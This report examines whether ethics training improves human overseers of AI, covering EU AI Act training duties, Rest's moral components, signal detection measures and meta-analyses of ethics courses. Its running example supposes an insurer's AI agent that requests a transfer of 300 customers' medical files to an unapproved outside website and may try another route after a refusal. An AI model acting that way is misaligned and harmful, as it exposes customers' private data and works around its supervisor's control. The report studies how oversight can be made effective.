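# Does Ethics Training Make Human Overseers of AI Systems Decide Better?

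## What overseers of AI decide, and what training the law asks of them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means giving people, called overseers, the job of approving, checking, correcting or stopping AI systems. Lawmakers and companies rely on overseers, and many rules require them to have some training. Ethics is an obvious subject to include, because overseers' decisions affect other people's jobs, health and privacy. Researchers have seldom tested directly whether studying ethics, or holding a certificate in it, leads overseers to decide better. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from evaluations of ethics courses, randomised trials, professional conduct records, armed forces, and experiments in which people check a machine's answers.

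### Two decisions

Suppose a company wants software to screen job applications, and its head of recruitment must decide whether to switch it on. She is a deployment approver, an overseer who decides whether an organisation may release a system or put it to a given use. In the vendor's tests, the software agreed with experienced recruiters 91 per cent of the time. A table near the back of the test report shows that it rejects qualified applicants who have spent a year or more out of work twice as often as other qualified applicants. Many of those who have been out of work are parents or people who have been ill. A good decision means finding that table, seeing that the difference in rejection rates has nothing to do with the job, and withholding approval until the vendor has fixed it. She might allow a narrower use in the meantime, such as checking applications for missing documents. If the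 report had shown no such difference and no other fault, the good decision would have been to approve the software, because a refusal would send recruiters back to skimming thousands of forms with biases of their own.

The second overseer is an agent supervisor at an insurer. He watches an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in many steps, using other software) clear a backlog of foreign-language claims, and he approves or refuses its actions. He receives about forty requests an hour. One of them reads "translate documents, batch 14". The attachment contains the medical files of 300 customers, and the recipient is a free translation website that has no contract with the insurer. A good supervisor opens the attachment, refuses the transfer, points the agent to the insurer's own translation tool and approves the harmless requests.

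Both decisions are moral, because the first case involves fairness and the second involves confidentiality. But each overseer has to notice a fact before any moral question comes up. A supervisor who cares a great deal about confidentiality will still approve the transfer if they never open the attachment.

Over many decisions, the important measure is discrimination, which in statistics means the ability to tell cases an overseer should refuse from cases he should approve. Suppose the supervisor handles 100 requests, ten of them harmful. Before a course, he refuses five of the ten harmful requests and nine of the 90 harmless ones. After it, he refuses eight of the harmful requests but also 36 of the harmless ones. An evaluator who counted only the harmful requests would report a success. A standard index of discrimination converts the two refusal rates into standard-deviation units on a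 bell curve and subtracts the harmless rate from the harmful one. His score on that index falls from 1.28 to 1.09. The course has made him more willing to refuse and slightly worse at telling the two kinds of request apart.

### Ethics training, AI literacy, technical training and credentials

Ethics training is instruction meant to improve how people recognise, judge and act on moral questions in their work. For the head of recruitment, it might be a seminar on fair treatment that includes case discussions. Armed forces also teach a related subject, law-of-war training, which covers the legal limits on force and the treatment of civilians and prisoners.

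AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks. Someone with AI literacy knows, for instance, that a high average accuracy can hide a high error rate for a small group. Technical training is narrower and teaches people what a particular system's scores mean, how to recognize its failures, and how to stop it.

A credential is a licence or certificate that a person gets by passing an exam or a course. It can certify knowledge of any of these subjects, or little more than attendance. In Britain, people who complete short courses on the government's AI Skills Hub earn a digital badge, as the think tank Interface notes in *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), and professional bodies offer certificates in AI governance.

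Real courses combine ethics with other material, so it is hard to tell what the ethics contributes. If the head of recruitment takes a two-day course with a morning on fairness and an afternoon on reading error tables, and then catches the gap in the vendor's report, the afternoon session alone may be the reason.

### How researchers measure whether training worked

Researchers usually compare trained people with untrained people and report an effect size, written d. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If trained people average 65 on a test, untrained people average 60 and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.5. When scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average trained person scores higher than about 69 per cent of the untrained group. The figure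 is about 58 per cent for a d of 0.2 and 79 per cent for a d of 0.8. The size of d does not show whether the test is important, so a large effect on a vocabulary quiz can matter less than a small effect on how often people approve harmful systems.

A null result means that a study detected no effect, either because there was none or because the study had too little data to detect it. If a course has a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with 20 people in each group would miss it roughly 85 times in 100 by the usual statistical standard. A trial would need about 175 people in each group to detect it 80 times in 100. A null result is therefore substantial evidence against a course only when the trial is large.

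Training can also backfire, leaving people doing worse than they would have without it. If trained staff make more errors in a year when the work got harder, but untrained staff's errors increase even more, the training still helped.

What counts as doing better or worse depends on what the researcher measures, and studies of training differ on this more than on anything else. Their outcomes fall into four levels:

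| Level of outcome | What the researcher looks at | The head of recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Facts, rules and terms that a person can recall | She answers quiz questions on what fair selection requires |
| Judgement on written cases | The choice or reasoning a person gives for a described situation | She reads about an invented screening tool and writes whether she would approve it |
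| Self-reported conduct | What people tell a researcher about their own behaviour | She ticks a box stating that she always checks error rates by group |
| Recorded conduct | What people did, as logs, files or observers show | The approval file shows that she held the tool back |

Success at one level is only weak evidence of success at the next. A written case states the relevant fact in its second sentence, but the insurer's supervisor had to open an attachment to find it. Self-reports can mislead because an ethics course also teaches people which answers sound respectable. Recorded conduct, which includes choices with real consequences that researchers observe in an experiment, comes closest to what the public wants from an overseer. But a disciplinary file holds only detected misconduct, and a course that encourages staff to report one another can raise the count even as behaviour improves.

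### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act took effect in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. It separates providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them. The strictest rules cover high-risk systems. These are AI systems for particular uses in fields such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement (Annex III), and AI in products that EU safety legislation already regulates (Annex I). Three of the Act's articles concern overseers.

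Article 14, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. For certain systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance, two trained people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though police, migration and border authorities may be exempt.

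The clause on automation bias is unusual because it writes a finding from psychology into a statute. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the clause's legal consequences and argues that the Act, by placing the duty mainly on providers, does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Enforcement is also awkward, because a regulator would have to establish what an overseer was aware of. Awareness belongs to the lowest of the four levels of outcome, so the insurer's supervisor could define automation bias perfectly and still approve batch 14 without proper scrutiny.

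The second paragraph of Article 26, on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The list includes authority and support because effective oversight depends on more than what the overseer knows. The paragraph doesn't set a syllabus, minimum hours or an exam. The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose but aren't binding, give some guidance. *Recital 91*, as ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, describes the necessary competence as "in particular an adequate level of AI literacy, training and authority". The fifth paragraph of Article 26 also requires a deployer with reason to think that a system presents a risk of the kind the Act defines to suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

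On a plain reading, Article 26(2) covers the people who oversee a high-risk system in operation. It fits neither of the two overseers above well. The head of recruitment is dealing with a high-risk use, but she makes her decision before the system starts running, and Article 26(2) does not mention the person who approves the purchase. The insurer's supervisor watches a running system, but an agent that gets claims translated is probably not high-risk.

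Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to providers and deployers of every kind of AI system. Cabral (2025), in a legal analysis, warned against confusing it with Article 26(2), because Article 4 requires a reasonable general understanding among staff, while Article 26(2) requires people equipped to oversee a particular high-risk system. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, instead requires measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and specifies that organisations need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The legislators said they made the change because a strict duty did not suit all organisations and burdened smaller firms in particular.

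Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says on its *AI literacy* page that organisations don't need a standardised course, outside certification or an AI officer. It says they should keep good records of what they did, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if harm results. Such records show that training happened. Interface distinguishes completion records from an assessment of whether anyone understood more afterwards, and advises against certification until somebody has built a validated measure. Its brief cites a 2024 review that found that validated AI literacy tests were built for students and general populations.

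The same regulation postponed the stricter duties in Articles 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products of Annex I. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, stresses that Article 26(2) keeps its more specific demands for competence and training, but in December 2026 only the softened Article 4 applies. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market when the rules start to apply come under them only if they change substantially afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs a screening tool in 2027 and never has it redesigned might therefore not owe its overseers any training under Article 26(2).

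None of the three articles mentions ethics. Article 14 protects things that matter morally, fundamental rights above all, but the abilities it lists are those of a competent operator. The Act's definition of AI literacy refers to awareness of risks and possible harm, which the Bundesnetzagentur interprets as including, for example, "ethical, legal and societal" risks. The Bundesnetzagentur also recommends ethical content for training, in a list it describes as neither binding nor exhaustive. The Act's references to ethics are in soft provisions. Recital 27 (in springlex's copy) cites 2019 guidelines with seven "non-binding ethical principles", and Article 95 (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy) includes the EU's ethical guidelines as material for voluntary codes of conduct. A deployer could therefore meet its training duties without teaching ethics as a subject. An ethics course that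 didn't cover how the system works or fails would be harder to defend as the "necessary" training for someone who has to interpret the system's output and stop it.

### The voluntary commitments in the United States

American employers face no comparable national duty. Interface points out that the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US federal agency, never uses the term "AI literacy" and calls only for staff to receive risk training relevant to their duties.

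On 29 September 2026, six of the largest AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. In early December the White House published dates for the commitments. By 31 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then the companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Members of the new teams may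 well advise on some of the world's most consequential deployment approvals, but none of the dated commitments covers their training, in ethics or anything else.

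## How ethics training could change an approval decision

The EU's rules do not require ethics training, but an employer might still provide it in the hope of better decisions. A course can only improve decisions by changing something an overseer does between receiving a request and answering it. Psychologists and researchers on human oversight have each divided that process into parts, and ethics training can affect some parts much more easily than others.

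### From noticing to acting

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral action into four components. *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, an article on how the features of a moral issue affect people's responses to it, lists them as sensitivity, judgement, motivation and character. Sensitivity means recognising a moral problem and understanding how events would lead to someone being hurt. Judgement means deciding which action is most justifiable. Motivation is the priority a person gives to doing right over other goals, such as finishing early or pleasing a manager. Character covers the persistence and practical skill needed to carry out the decision.

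The insurer's supervisor must complete four steps to stop "translate documents, batch 14" from sending medical files to an outside website. First, he must notice the problem by opening the attachment, seeing where the files would go, and realising what that could mean for 300 customers. Second, he must judge that the transfer should not go ahead, even though those customers are waiting for their money. Third, he must intend to stop it, which requires that stopping it matter more to him than clearing his queue. Fourth, he must refuse the request, and refuse again if the agent tries another route.

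Rest thought the components were distinct, so someone could be good at one and poor at another. *The independence of James Rest's components of morality* (2013) tested this using the records of 385 dental students, with a separate measure for each component. If Rest was right, a course that raises scores on a test of moral judgement may leave the other three components unchanged.

Course designers have used the model for decades. Narvaez (2017) treats its components as skills that people develop as they go from novice to expert, and says that experts in moral sensitivity read a situation quickly and accurately. On that view, practice with realistic requests should help a supervisor notice moral issues more than lectures on moral theory would.

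However, a supervisor can miss a problem either by never opening the attachment or by opening it, reading the web address and thinking only about the quality of the translation. Ethics training suits the second case, in which the supervisor has the facts but misses their moral meaning. It may also persuade some supervisors to open more attachments, but it does not teach them which web addresses the insurer has approved, or give them more than the 90 seconds they have for each request at forty requests an hour.

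### What an overseer needs

Rest's model describes what happens inside a person. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, add the overseer's circumstances. They propose that human oversight is effective when the overseer meets four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- **Epistemic access:** the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
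- **Self-control:** the overseer can choose any of the available actions and follow through.
- **Fitting intentions:** the overseer wants to reduce risks, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

"On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight" holds that someone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. It therefore summarises effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. How much of each condition an overseer needs depends on the job. A person working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone who oversees a tool for ranking university applicants may only need the ability to disregard its advice and report faults.

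Ethics training bears most directly on an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees an admissions system and deliberately overturns high rankings for people of colour. A course probably would not reform such a person. Conflicts between legitimate duties are probably more common. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who has to prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. The head of recruitment would face a similar conflict if her employer judged her on how fast she filled vacancies. A course might help her recognise the conflict, but only her employer could remove it.

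Ethics training has less room to improve epistemic access, though an overseer sometimes needs to know about moral or cultural norms to notice a risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides monitoring into three requirements: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must detect it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. If the vendor's report had left out the rejection rates for people with career gaps, the head of recruitment could not have discovered the problem through moral insight. Ethics can help most with interpretation, which depends partly on how serious an overseer thinks a mistake would be.

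Ethics training mostly cannot increase an overseer's causal power. It cannot repair a stop button or give a junior employee the authority to overrule a sales director. It also does little for the self-control of an overseer who is exhausted or has watched a reliable system for six uneventful hours.

Sterz and colleagues say that training could in principle improve all four conditions, but they mean training in general, such as practice with a system's errors, learning to recognise one's own lapses of attention, and learning what the job demands. Only the last of these looks much like an ethics course. Their chart of helpful and harmful factors lists plausible influences without estimating their size.

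### A worked example

Suppose the agent supervisor handles 1,000 requests and ought to refuse 50 of them. He notices a problem in 40 per cent of the 50, which is 20 requests. He judges 80 per cent of those correctly, which leaves 16, and he acts on 75 per cent of the 16. He therefore stops 12 harmful requests and lets 38 through. The percentages are invented, and the last one combines intending with acting. The calculation is:

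harmful requests stopped = 50 × share noticed × share judged correctly × share acted on

An ethics course that raises his rate of correct judgement from 80 to 90 per cent would let him stop 13.5 harmful requests on average. Even with perfect judgement he would stop only 15, because he fails to notice 30 of the harmful requests and so never judges them. A course that instead raises the share of harmful requests he notices from 40 to 60 per cent would let him stop 18.

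Training could also improve one step and damage another. The ethics course might raise his correct judgement to 90 per cent but make him so sure of his moral instincts that he opens fewer attachments, and his noticing falls to 35 per cent. He would then stop 11.8 harmful requests, slightly fewer than before the course. The two effects cancel out when noticing falls to 35.6 per cent, so a drop of less than five percentage points in noticing offsets a gain of ten points in judgement. A written test at the end of the course would measure only the gain, because it supplies the facts he would have to notice for himself at work.

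The calculation assumes that changing one step doesn't affect the others, which may be too simple. The requests he newly notices could be subtler than the rest. If he judged only half of the ten extra requests correctly, better noticing would lead him to stop 15.75 requests rather than the calculated 18, which is still more than he would stop with better judgement.

The starting percentages matter more than this. An overseer who notices 90 per cent of problems but judges only 40 per cent of those correctly has much more to gain from ethics training. Some deployment approvers may be in this position, since they have weeks to read a vendor's report and the hard part is deciding whether a difference between groups is unfair. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people who check a stream of machine output often have more trouble noticing problems than judging them.

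### Better discrimination or more refusals

The supervisor also handles 950 acceptable requests. Before the course he wrongly refuses 2 per cent of them, which is 19. If the course makes him warier and he wrongly refuses 5 per cent, that is about 48, and each wrong refusal delays somebody's claim.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate discrimination from strictness, or how little evidence a person needs before refusing. An ordinary success rate mixes the two. The table applies the index of discrimination introduced earlier to several versions of the supervisor.

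| The supervisor | Harmful requests stopped (of 50) | Acceptable requests refused (of 950) | Discrimination index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 12 | 19 | 1.35 |
| Judges 90 per cent correctly | 13.5 | 19 | 1.44 |
| Notices 60 per cent | 18 | 19 | 1.70 |
| Judges 90 per cent correctly but notices 35 per cent | 11.8 | 19 | 1.34 |
| Judges 90 per cent correctly but refuses more acceptable requests | 13.5 | 48 | 1.03 |
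| Becomes stricter, with no change in discrimination | 19 | 48 | 1.35 |

In the last row, a supervisor who has only become stricter stops 19 harmful requests, one more than the supervisor who has learned to notice more. But 19 is an overestimate, because it assumes that harmful requests range smoothly from obvious to well hidden. A file with a bland label looks innocent to even the strictest supervisor if nobody opens it.

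Still, a stricter overseer is sometimes a better one. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people check AI-assisted work, sets out the standard rule for how much evidence to demand. Applied to the supervisor, the rule tells him to refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where

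β = (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests) × (cost of a wrongful refusal ÷ cost of a wrongful approval)

The second ratio compares how bad the two errors are, with each measured against the right decision on the same kind of request. With 950 harmless and 50 harmful requests, the first ratio is 19. If a wrongful approval is 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, β is 1, and he should refuse whenever the evidence is likelier to come from a harmful request than a harmless one. If it is 190 times as bad, β is 0.1, and he should refuse even when the evidence is almost ten times likelier to come from a harmless request.

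Under the same bell-curve model, the supervisor's β is about 6.4 before the course. That would be ideal only if a wrongful approval were about three times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and sending 300 people's medical files to a stranger is surely worse than that. An ethics course that made him take the leak more seriously could therefore improve his decisions even if he got no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Becoming stricter in this way would lead him to wrongly refuse about four more requests for each extra harmful one he stops, which is worthwhile for medical files but not for misspelt addresses. He may also be able to raise the matter with whoever has the right to decide. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends this when an action breaks no written rule, and counts blocking such an action as a false alarm.

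Research on other subjects suggests that training people to be suspicious can make them stricter without making them better at telling true from false. In *He's guilty!*, Meissner and Kassin (2002) found that neither training nor experience made people better at judging whether suspects were lying, but both appeared to make them readier to see deceit. Later reviews report that such training modestly improves accuracy. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed studies of two online games that teach players to spot fake news. When the true and false items were comparable, players got no better at telling them apart and called more of both false. Neither paper tested ethics training, but ethics courses also often dwell on cases of wrongdoing, so an evaluator should check for the same pattern.

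A change of this kind may not show up in overall accuracy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI adviser can change how much evidence its users demand while their results look the same, and that expertise in the subject does not prevent this.

All these measures also work only if somebody knows the right answer, which is not always the case in questions of fairness. *Automation bias in the AI Act* describes a hypothetical vendor of recruitment software that sets its own minimum selection rates for minority groups, and raises the question of whether the customer's overseer has to accept that definition of fairness. If an ethics course led the overseer to reject the vendor's standard, an evaluator using that standard would count the rejection as an error.

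### How training might do harm

Some research ethics courses have left students with worse test scores, but the scores alone do not explain why. There are several possible explanations, but they are still hypotheses when applied to overseers.

The worked example is a case of overconfidence. Someone who has passed an ethics course may trust their first impression and look less closely. Research on lie detection offers a partial parallel. In one early experiment, observers who had learned a police method for spotting liars were less accurate and more confident than untrained observers. If the course made agent supervisors overconfident, logs would record fewer opened attachments afterward.

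Ethics training could damage judgement by helping people rationalise. A course gives them a vocabulary for defending decisions, and they can use it to defend whichever decision suits them. For example, a supervisor who is behind on his queue might approve batch 14 on the grounds that prompt payment benefits 300 customers and the risk to each is small. His log would still show that he opened the file, and his written reasons might be longer and more polished than before the training.

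Compulsory courses might also cause resentment. Employees may see an order to study ethics as an accusation, or as the company's way of shifting blame onto them, and then put less effort into a job that depends on their willingness to look for problems. An employer could test this by randomly assigning staff either to a compulsory course or to an optional invitation to the same course, then comparing how the two groups behave afterwards. The comparison would need to include people who declined the invitation, because those who accepted probably cared more about ethics already.

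### Moral licensing

Psychologists have studied a fourth possible route to harm, moral licensing, much more closely. It means behaving worse after doing something good, as if the good deed permitted it. An overseer who has completed an ethics course might feel that their integrity is no longer in question and so check less carefully.

The best-known demonstration of moral licensing, published by the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, also involved hiring. People who first had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more likely to express discriminatory preferences about an imaginary job. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (2015) pooled the many similar experiments that followed and found an average effect of d = 0.31. The effects were larger in published studies than in unpublished ones, a warning sign that experiments finding no effect were going unpublished.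 Kuper and Bott corrected for this with two statistical methods in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019). One method reduced the effect to 0.18 and the other to -0.05, which is practically zero. They thought the true effect might lie between these estimates.

Attempts to repeat the experiments have mostly found little or no support for the theory. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an effect size of 0.87 for the 2001 finding, but a large project across many laboratories obtained only 0.15. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated one of the 2001 studies online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero for choices about ethnicity and reversed for choices about gender. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* tested a different claim,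 that writing about their own good qualities makes people less generous, and failed to confirm it with samples of 105, 150 and 940.

*Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest check. The researchers chose studies at random from those that could run online, to avoid picking easy targets. They registered their methods in advance and aimed for samples two and a half times the size of the originals. Of the 25 findings examined, 73 per cent had originally shown licensing. In the replications, 8 per cent did, 72 per cent showed no effect, and 20 per cent showed moral consistency, in which a good deed leads to more good behaviour.

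Licensing may still occur under narrower conditions. Ferguson and colleagues combined 217 results from 31,242 people and found it reliably only when researchers measured bad acts, such as cheating, rather than a drop in good acts, such as giving to charity. The average effect in those studies was 0.25. A careless approval is hard to classify because the supervisor does something harmful by failing to do something useful.

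In *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues offer a reason why online replications fail. They argue that people license themselves to behave worse when others have seen them behave well, because a good reputation makes a later lapse less damaging. Across 115 experiments, the effect was 0.65 among people who knew they were being observed and 0.13 among unobserved people. After correction for publication bias, the estimates were 0.51 and about zero. The figure for observed people rests on only 11 results from 546 participants and has a plausible range of 0 to 0.79. If it holds up, it would matter for overseers, whose managers can see both their certificates and their decisions.

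The licensing experiments typically asked people to perform, recall or imagine a good deed. Attending a course because an employer requires it hardly counts as one, so licensing is a weak reason to expect ethics training to backfire. Overconfidence has been studied less in this context, but it is more directly relevant to the overseer's job because it affects whether he opens the attachment.

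## What tests taken after ethics courses show

Most research on whether ethics training works relies on tests that students take at the end of a course. Much of it concerns scientists, because universities had many research ethics courses to evaluate. American research bodies began requiring this training for grant holders in the early 1990s, in response to serious cases of misconduct. Other studies cover business and medical students. These courses did not cover overseeing machines, but if ethics courses could not even raise test scores, there would be little reason to expect them to improve an overseer's decisions.

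### How teachers test a course

The easiest test to write is a knowledge quiz. In a typical question, test-takers pick the item on a list that does not count as a contribution to a scientific paper. In other tests, they read about a situation, such as a student discovering that a senior colleague has dropped inconvenient data, and say what they would do. Graders then score how ethical the choice is, or how good the reasons for it are.

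The best-known standard test is the Defining Issues Test, which James Rest devised in the 1970s. The later version presents five moral dilemmas and lists twelve considerations that might bear on each. The test-taker ranks the four most important considerations for each dilemma, and these earn four, three, two and one points. The best-known score is the percentage of the 50 available points that go to principled considerations, so someone who gives them 20 points scores 40. Katsarov, Andorno and colleagues (2021) explain in *Effective Strategies for Research Integrity Training* that the test gives higher scores to people who put principled reasons ahead of both self-interest and conventional reasons, such as obeying the law. This makes it an awkward test for overseers. The insurer's supervisor might decide well by refusing to send medical files to an outside website simply because the law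 forbids it, but that kind of reason earns no points.

Students' scores can improve between a test before a course and one after it because the students mature, learn from other courses and remember the questions. Many teachers still treat the improvement as the course's effect. A control group of similar students who don't take the course shows how much they would have improved anyway, and the comparison is fairest when students are assigned to the two groups at random.

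Evaluations of medical ethics teaching rarely meet this standard. Moreira, Teixeira and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of medical ethics education*, reviewed 26 studies of medical students and doctors. Eleven had an untrained control group, five described assigning people at random, and eight checked results again months or years later. Nineteen studies reported a statistically significant improvement, four found none and three had mixed results. That count overstates the courses' success, since one of the nineteen found an improvement on only one of six scales and another gave no statistics for what it called a dramatic improvement. Moreira and colleagues still think teaching medical ethics has a positive effect, but they call the evidence weak.

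Several studies suggest that some medical students and junior doctors become less sensitive to ethical issues as they train, so a before-and-after comparison can also hide a course's benefit.

Only seven of the 21 medical studies that used questionnaires used one that researchers had standardised and validated, meaning checked that it measures what it should. In Retraction Watch's *Do interventions to reduce misconduct actually work?* (2016), two researchers who had reviewed attempts to prevent scientific misconduct said that many of the studies they reviewed used unvalidated scoring, especially for attitudes and knowledge. They also said that some reports described a course only by the number and length of its sessions, so other universities could not have copied it even if it had worked.

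### How a meta-analysis combines the results

A meta-analysis pools many evaluations to estimate an average effect. Researchers convert each result to an effect size, d, and then usually take a weighted average:

pooled d = sum of (weight × d) ÷ sum of weights

weight = 1 ÷ (variance due to chance in that study + variance of true effects between courses)

The first variance is larger in small studies, so they get less weight. The second allows for possible differences in how well the courses work. Suppose one evaluation has 20 people in each group and finds a d of 0.8, while another has 200 in each group and finds 0.2. If both courses had the same true effect, the second variance would be zero, the large study would get about eleven times the weight of the small one, and the pooled d would be 0.25. If true effects varied between courses with a standard deviation of about 0.3, the large study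 would get only about twice the weight, and the pooled d would be 0.41.

The second calculation is usually more sensible because ethics courses vary so much. But it also gives small studies more influence, which makes the average more vulnerable to publication bias, since small studies with disappointing results are the easiest to leave unpublished.

### The main estimates

Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, pooled 26 evaluations and found an average effect size of about 0.37, which means the average trained person scores higher than about 64 per cent of untrained people. Waples, Antes and colleagues (2009), in *A meta-analytic investigation of business ethics instruction*, examined 25 business ethics programmes and found only a "minimal" effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness.

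In *What is working, what is not, and what we need to know*, Medeiros, Watts and colleagues extended the work on business ethics to training inside companies, which is closer to what an overseer would receive. They attribute the large differences between courses to vague requirements, which tell schools and employers to teach ethics without saying what to teach or how. The EU's AI Act also leaves the syllabus to employers, so courses for overseers could vary just as widely, and the average result of past courses would be a poor guide to any one of them.

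*Are Ethics Training Programs Improving?* by Watts, Medeiros and colleagues (2017) is the most detailed of these analyses, covering 66 studies of 106 science ethics courses with 10,069 trainees. The table shows the paper's averages. Beside each is the share of untrained people whom the average trained person would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

| Evaluations pooled by Watts and colleagues | d | Untrained people outscored by the average trainee |
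|---|---|---|
| All courses | 0.48 | 68% |
| Tests of knowledge | 0.78 | 78% |
| Tests of ethical decision making | 0.51 | 69% |
| Tests of moral judgement | 0.25 | 60% |
| Published studies | 0.59 | 72% |
| Unpublished studies | 0.25 | 60% |
| Voluntary courses | 0.52 | 70% |
| Mandatory courses | 0.26 | 60% |
| Better-quality measures | 0.28 | 61% |
| Weaker measures | 0.57 | 72% |

An overall effect of 0.48 is respectable for a course. With an effect of 0.26, the average trained person would outscore about 60 per cent of untrained people, a fairly small gain over the 50 per cent expected without training. If we picked one trained and one untrained person at random, the trained person would have the higher score about 57 times in 100.

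The largest average comes from tests of knowledge, which are also the furthest from an overseer's decisions. Published studies show larger effects than unpublished ones, which suggests that the overall average is too high, although the unpublished studies may have evaluated worse courses. Weaker measures also show larger effects than better ones, which again suggests that the average is too high. If an employer made a course compulsory and evaluated it with a sound test, it would be reasonable to expect an effect of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The effect could be smaller still, because one evaluation can have several of the features associated with smaller effects, but the averages don't show how far those reductions overlap.

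Watts and colleagues found almost no decay in the gains over time, which would be good news for employers who train people once a year, but only eight effect sizes support this finding. In medicine, Moreira and colleagues found eight studies that included a later check. The benefit lasted in four, did not last in three, and one had mixed results. These findings don't yet establish that the effects of ethics courses last.

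### Newer meta-analyses

Katsarov and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had combined outcomes that courses affect differently. They noted that people's scores on different moral abilities tend to be only weakly related, citing the study of dental students that tested whether Rest's four components are independent. They therefore pooled the results for each outcome separately, using 75 effect sizes from 30 studies of research ethics courses.

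The average effect was 0.64 for knowledge, 0.42 for sensitivity and 0.41 for judgement. Correcting for studies that appeared to be missing lowered the effect for judgement to 0.33 but did not change the one for knowledge. Published and unpublished studies had similar results, unlike in Watts and colleagues' analysis. Only 13 of Watts and colleagues' 66 studies met the criteria for the newer analysis. Many of the others were about professional ethics in fields such as nursing.

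The most useful result for someone designing a course is that practical courses improved judgement by 0.63 on average, while what Katsarov and colleagues call deliberative courses improved it by only 0.13, a figure that chance could explain. Students in deliberative courses work through concrete problems without considering the emotions and social pressures involved, while practical courses include those pressures. A deliberative course might ask the insurer's supervisor whether medical files may go to an outside website. A practical one might ask him what he would be tempted to do if he were forty requests behind, his manager were waiting and the file had a harmless name.

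These figures come from only 11 and 12 effect sizes, and the practical courses may also have had better teachers. Katsarov and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but they chose their final statistical models from hundreds they tried. An employer who has to choose would still do better to copy the practical courses.

Teaching rules had less consistent results. Students who applied ethical guidelines during a course gained 0.81 in knowledge, against 0.43 for those who covered them only superficially. For judgement, the average was 0.37 in courses where students applied guidelines and 1.08 in courses without any, though the second figure rests on only three effect sizes. Katsarov and colleagues had predicted that rules would not improve judgement, because people can defer to a clear rule instead of thinking for themselves. Such deference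 matters less in an overseer than in a philosophy student. The insurer would be happy for its supervisor to follow a clear rule about which translation websites he may use, and it needs his judgement mainly for requests that no rule covers.

The evidence on course length is also too mixed for an employer to use in deciding between a half-day course and a week. Watts and colleagues found larger gains from courses of under eight hours (0.61) than from those of sixteen hours or more (0.39). Katsarov and colleagues suspected that short courses looked better because evaluators more often tested them with knowledge quizzes. But their averages for judgement also fall with length, from 0.85 for courses of under five hours (based on only three effect sizes) to 0.20 for those of more than 20 hours. When they combined attitudes, sensitivity and behaviour, the longest courses instead had about twice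 the effect of the shortest.

*Education is Effective in Improving Students' Ethical and Moral Outcomes* (Basarkod and Cahill, 2024) provides stronger evidence that education causes the gains. It pooled 246 effect sizes from 66 randomised trials with 9,978 students, and found improvements in all four of Rest's components. Because the trials assigned students at random, ordinary maturing can't explain the results. However, the trials covered every level of education from primary school upwards, and a programme that helps ten-year-olds think about fairness may have little in common with a two-hour course for insurance staff.

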